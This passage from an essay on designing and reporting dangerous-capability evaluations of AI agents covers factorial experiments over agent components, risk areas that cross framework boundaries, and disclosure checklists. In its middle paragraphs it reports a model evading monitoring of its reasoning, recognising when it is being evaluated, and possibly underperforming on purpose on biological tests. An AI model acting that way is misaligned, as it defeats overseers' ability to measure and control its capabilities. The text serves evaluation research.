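With ten components, however, fitting a model takes far fewer runs than testing every configuration directly. A model with an average, ten main effects and 45 two-way interactions has 56 numbers to estimate. If higher-order interactions are negligible and the runs are independent, 7,680 runs, each using a randomly chosen configuration, would be enough to predict the success rate of any of the 1,024 configurations with a standard error of about 4.3 points. Testing every configuration directly with the same precision would take about 140,000 runs.

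Such an experiment can even catch some interactions that the model leaves out. Suppose the agent succeeds 40% of the time with three particular components and 10% of the time otherwise. A prediction based only on cells with at most two components would be 10% for the dangerous combination. In the randomised experiment, about an eighth of the runs have all three, so the two-way model would predict about 36%.

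When customers can't change a product's configuration, the evaluator should test that configuration directly. When customers can choose among many components, the evaluator should use a factorial experiment to find the configurations most likely to be dangerous, then test those directly with new runs, because the highest of 1,024 predictions is probably too high.

Neither method can cover a component that does not exist yet, so a product like dots needs its own test. A developer deciding which component to restrict mainly needs the success rate with each component removed, in addition to the full configuration's score. In the strong version of the agent, restricting either memory or the tool would keep it below the 30% threshold.

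Both methods make it easy to overlook combinations that cross the boundaries between a safety framework's risk areas. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is used to identify capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without additional mitigations. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons-related information, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, and includes an exploratory approach to misalignment. Those five areas form ten pairs, and an evaluator who tests the strongest agent separately in each area may never give it a task that needs two of them.

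OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) likewise has separate sections on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusions that Astra and its sibling model Sol both meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but only Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. An AI system that can both speed up AI research and avoid monitoring is more worrying than one that can do only one of these. Comparing Astra with Sol can't isolate the effect of that combination, because they may differ in many other ways.

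GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, and Mowshowitz worries that models may be deliberately underperforming on biological tests. If awareness of a test changes how a model uses a capability, the most important cell is the one where the model doesn't suspect a test. Evaluators can make tests more realistic but can't simply remove that awareness, so even a direct test of the strongest configuration may underestimate what it can do.

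### What a report should disclose

A reader can carry out the whole audit if a report includes:

- every configuration tested, with the model version, components, safeguards, time limit and number of attempts allowed;
- the number of successes, runs and distinct items in each configuration, and which items are related;
- any runs that the evaluator excluded or that stopped early, since GPT-6 Astra's record on Zero Energy is either 11 out of 11 or 11 out of 12, depending on how the reader counts the interrupted one;
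- the combinations that the evaluator considered but did not test, with the reasons;
- the result that would have changed the decision, chosen before the evaluation began;
- a dated log of corrections and new components, like the one OpenAI attached to its GPT-6 Astra card.

The most useful addition would be the results for individual items, because readers need them to calculate the standard error of an interaction in a paired design. Developers can publish these results without the questions, which they may have good reason to keep secret if they are dangerous. For an evaluation with 400 items and four cells, a table with 400 numbered rows, four columns of scores and a column marking related items is enough.
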